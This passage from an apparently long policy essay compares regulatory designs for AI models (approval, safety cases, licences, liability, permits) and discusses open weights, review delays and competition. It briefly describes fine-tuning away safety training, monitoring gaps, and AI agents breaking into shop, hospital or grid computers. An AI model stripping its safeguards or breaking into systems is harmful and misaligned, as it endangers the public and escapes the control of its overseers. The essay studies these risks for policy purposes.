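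Senate bill negotiators have considered dividing the burden of proof. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company that received no request could release its model without proving anything.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

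Suppose a second model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed this ability as an example of a dangerous capability, but wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to pose such severe risks. But in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help of this kind. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July.

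| Design | What the developer must show | Who has the burden of proof | If evidence is missing | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine-style approval | Benefits, such as faster vaccine research, outweigh the risk of an attack | The developer | Refusal, or access only for vetted laboratories | Evidence that the risk is higher than officials thought |
| Safety case | The safeguards withstand determined attackers, with a margin for error | The developer | No release | A way around the safeguards, or a failure of monitoring |
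| Standards-based licence | The model's hazard level and the safeguards for that level | The developer | Officials assume the highest plausible level | A breach, or a move to a higher level |
| Liability with insurance | Nothing, unless an insurer asks | The victims | The release goes ahead | Nothing before an attack |
| Incidental-harm permit | An expected number of deaths | The developer | Refusal, if the law requires a number | Nothing useful before an attack |

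Neither the permit nor the medicine-style design works well here, because both need an estimate of the risk of an attack, and nobody has one. An official weighing that risk against the model's benefits might approve the model if the risk were 1 in 100,000 a year but reject it if the risk were 1 in 1,000.

Liability fails because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. If an attack killed a million people, the loss would be $13 trillion at $13 million per death, roughly the figure US agencies use, but a developer worth $500 billion could lose only that much. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the public's expected loss is $13 billion a year, while the developer's is at most $500 million. The threat of lawsuits would therefore justify spending less than 4% of what preventing the attack is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts could narrow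 this gap by awarding extra damages in smaller cases that might easily have been catastrophes, but this would help only if a smaller case came first.

A safety case suits this model best. The developer can measure what the model does with its safeguards off, how long expert attackers take to get past them, and how quickly it notices and closes an account. Officials can also withdraw approval before anyone dies. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's automated screening, for example, would have disproved any claim that the company was checking all relevant conversations. The remaining danger, as in the Nimrod case, is that everyone believes the argument because nothing has gone wrong yet.

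Lawmakers could also take some of these decisions away from officials. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group published on December 4, 2026, would require independent tests before companies use or deploy certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. The developer of a banned system couldn't win approval with a persuasive argument or by promising benefits such as vaccines. But lawmakers would have to define the most dangerous systems in a way that still works for new ones.

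### Models that nobody can recall

Every design except liability relies on someone being able to stop a deployment that goes wrong. A developer gives up that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model on their own machines, and revoking the developer's permit would not delete those copies. Houses built under a wildlife permit also remain after the permit is revoked, but copies of a model can keep spreading.

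Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues largely undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore have to test the model after modifying it as a hostile user could. Salvador similarly suggests that such tests should include retraining the model to reveal its worst behaviour.

If the assistant's developer published its weights, it would also stop seeing most of the conversations. Its chance of detecting harm on other people's machines would be close to zero, so a count of no dangerous replies would not show that there had been few. A permit with weekly limits and a reopener would be meaningless. The regulator would have to make a single decision about all the harm the weights might ever do, and collect any financial security before publication.

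The regulator could require the developer to run the model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. That would give a good estimate of ordinary failures such as wrong doses, but it would not show what people would do with the safeguards removed. In the biological case, working safeguards are the only reason to accept the model, so a sensible regulator would not let the developer publish the weights.

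For models without such abilities, the benefits of open release may well justify the loss of control. Researchers can study these models freely, and small companies can build on them without fearing that the developers will withdraw them.

A refusal would probably survive a challenge in an American court. Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to free speech likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They caution that the law on software is unsettled. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a researcher challenged a licence requirement that stopped him from publishing an encryption program, and the case ended without a binding precedent. But a refusal would bind only developers within the government's reach, and some of the strongest open models come from China.

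### Delay and competition

Critics of approval say it keeps useful products from people who need them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he attributed most of the decline to the law. Others replied that some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that new drugs had become rarer in other countries too.

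Reviewing a new version of the assistant before release could either prolong harm or prevent it. Suppose the new version would halve dangerous replies, from 2,000 a week to 1,000. A review lasting 17 weeks, about as long as San Bruno's, would leave users with 17,000 dangerous replies that the new version would have avoided. But if the new version is worse than its developer thinks and gives 6,000 a week, releasing it without a review would add 68,000 over the same period. If a review always caught the bad version, it would reduce the expected number of dangerous replies whenever the chance of a bad version exceeded 20%.

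That result depends on nobody noticing the problem for 17 weeks. If monitoring caught a bad version after four weeks, releasing it would add only 16,000 dangerous replies, and the long review would be worthwhile only if more than half of new versions were bad. A short review with good monitoring is therefore better than a long review for harms that a regulator can count and stop. A longer review is easier to justify for a pathogen or published weights, because monitoring doesn't help in the same way.

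A regulator could also start earlier. Under Salvador's plan, officials and the developer agree on the tests while the model is still in training. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, along with mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's proposal regulatory capture.

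Sacks's charge reflects the other half of the objection, that approval favours large firms. Experienced applicants know what officials want, and a $15 million test costs 15 cents per user for a company with 100 million users but $15 per user for one with 1 million. Salvador thinks this is easy to fix, because only a few large companies would train models above his threshold and the government could subsidise newcomers.

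His own figures weaken that reply. He cites a projection that the cost of a model with the abilities implied by his threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the agency lowered the threshold to keep covering models with those abilities, it would soon be regulating small companies. It would miss powerful models if it left the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and would already have missed most of Anthropic's in 2026.

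A permit can be fairer to newcomers if it limits the number of incidents. To show that the assistant causes fewer than one break-in a week, its developer needs 30 million trial tasks. A company with a hundredth of the use would need only 300,000 to show the same, which would cost $150,000, or the same 15 cents per user as the larger developer. But a hundred such companies could together cause up to a hundred break-ins a week, so giving small firms this advantage would also require a limit on the total across companies.

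### A permit inside another design

Congress could combine the permit with one of the other designs. A developer would first have to satisfy a separate rule on catastrophic risk, with a safety case judged against hazard levels set by the government. It could then apply for a permit covering measurable side effects, such as dangerous replies to people in crisis and wrong doses of medicine. Similarly, a builder with an incidental take permit under wildlife law still needs planning permission.

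Most current federal proposals concern only catastrophes, so the permit would cover harms they leave out. Its two parts, for everyday harm and catastrophic risk, should also give developers different rights. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when. For everyday harm, a developer could be entitled to a permit once it meets known conditions, as a wildlife applicant is. For catastrophic risk, officials should be able to refuse approval if they are not convinced, and complying with the permit should not be a defence.

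Break-ins by AI agents would be hard to classify. An agent that breaks into a shop's computer causes a small, countable harm, but the same behaviour in a hospital network or a power grid could kill many people. If the permit allowed a few break-ins a week, the developer might treat each as routine, even though any of them could have been catastrophic. The law could limit the permit to break-ins that do minor damage and require the developer to also report every break-in to the officials responsible for catastrophic risk.
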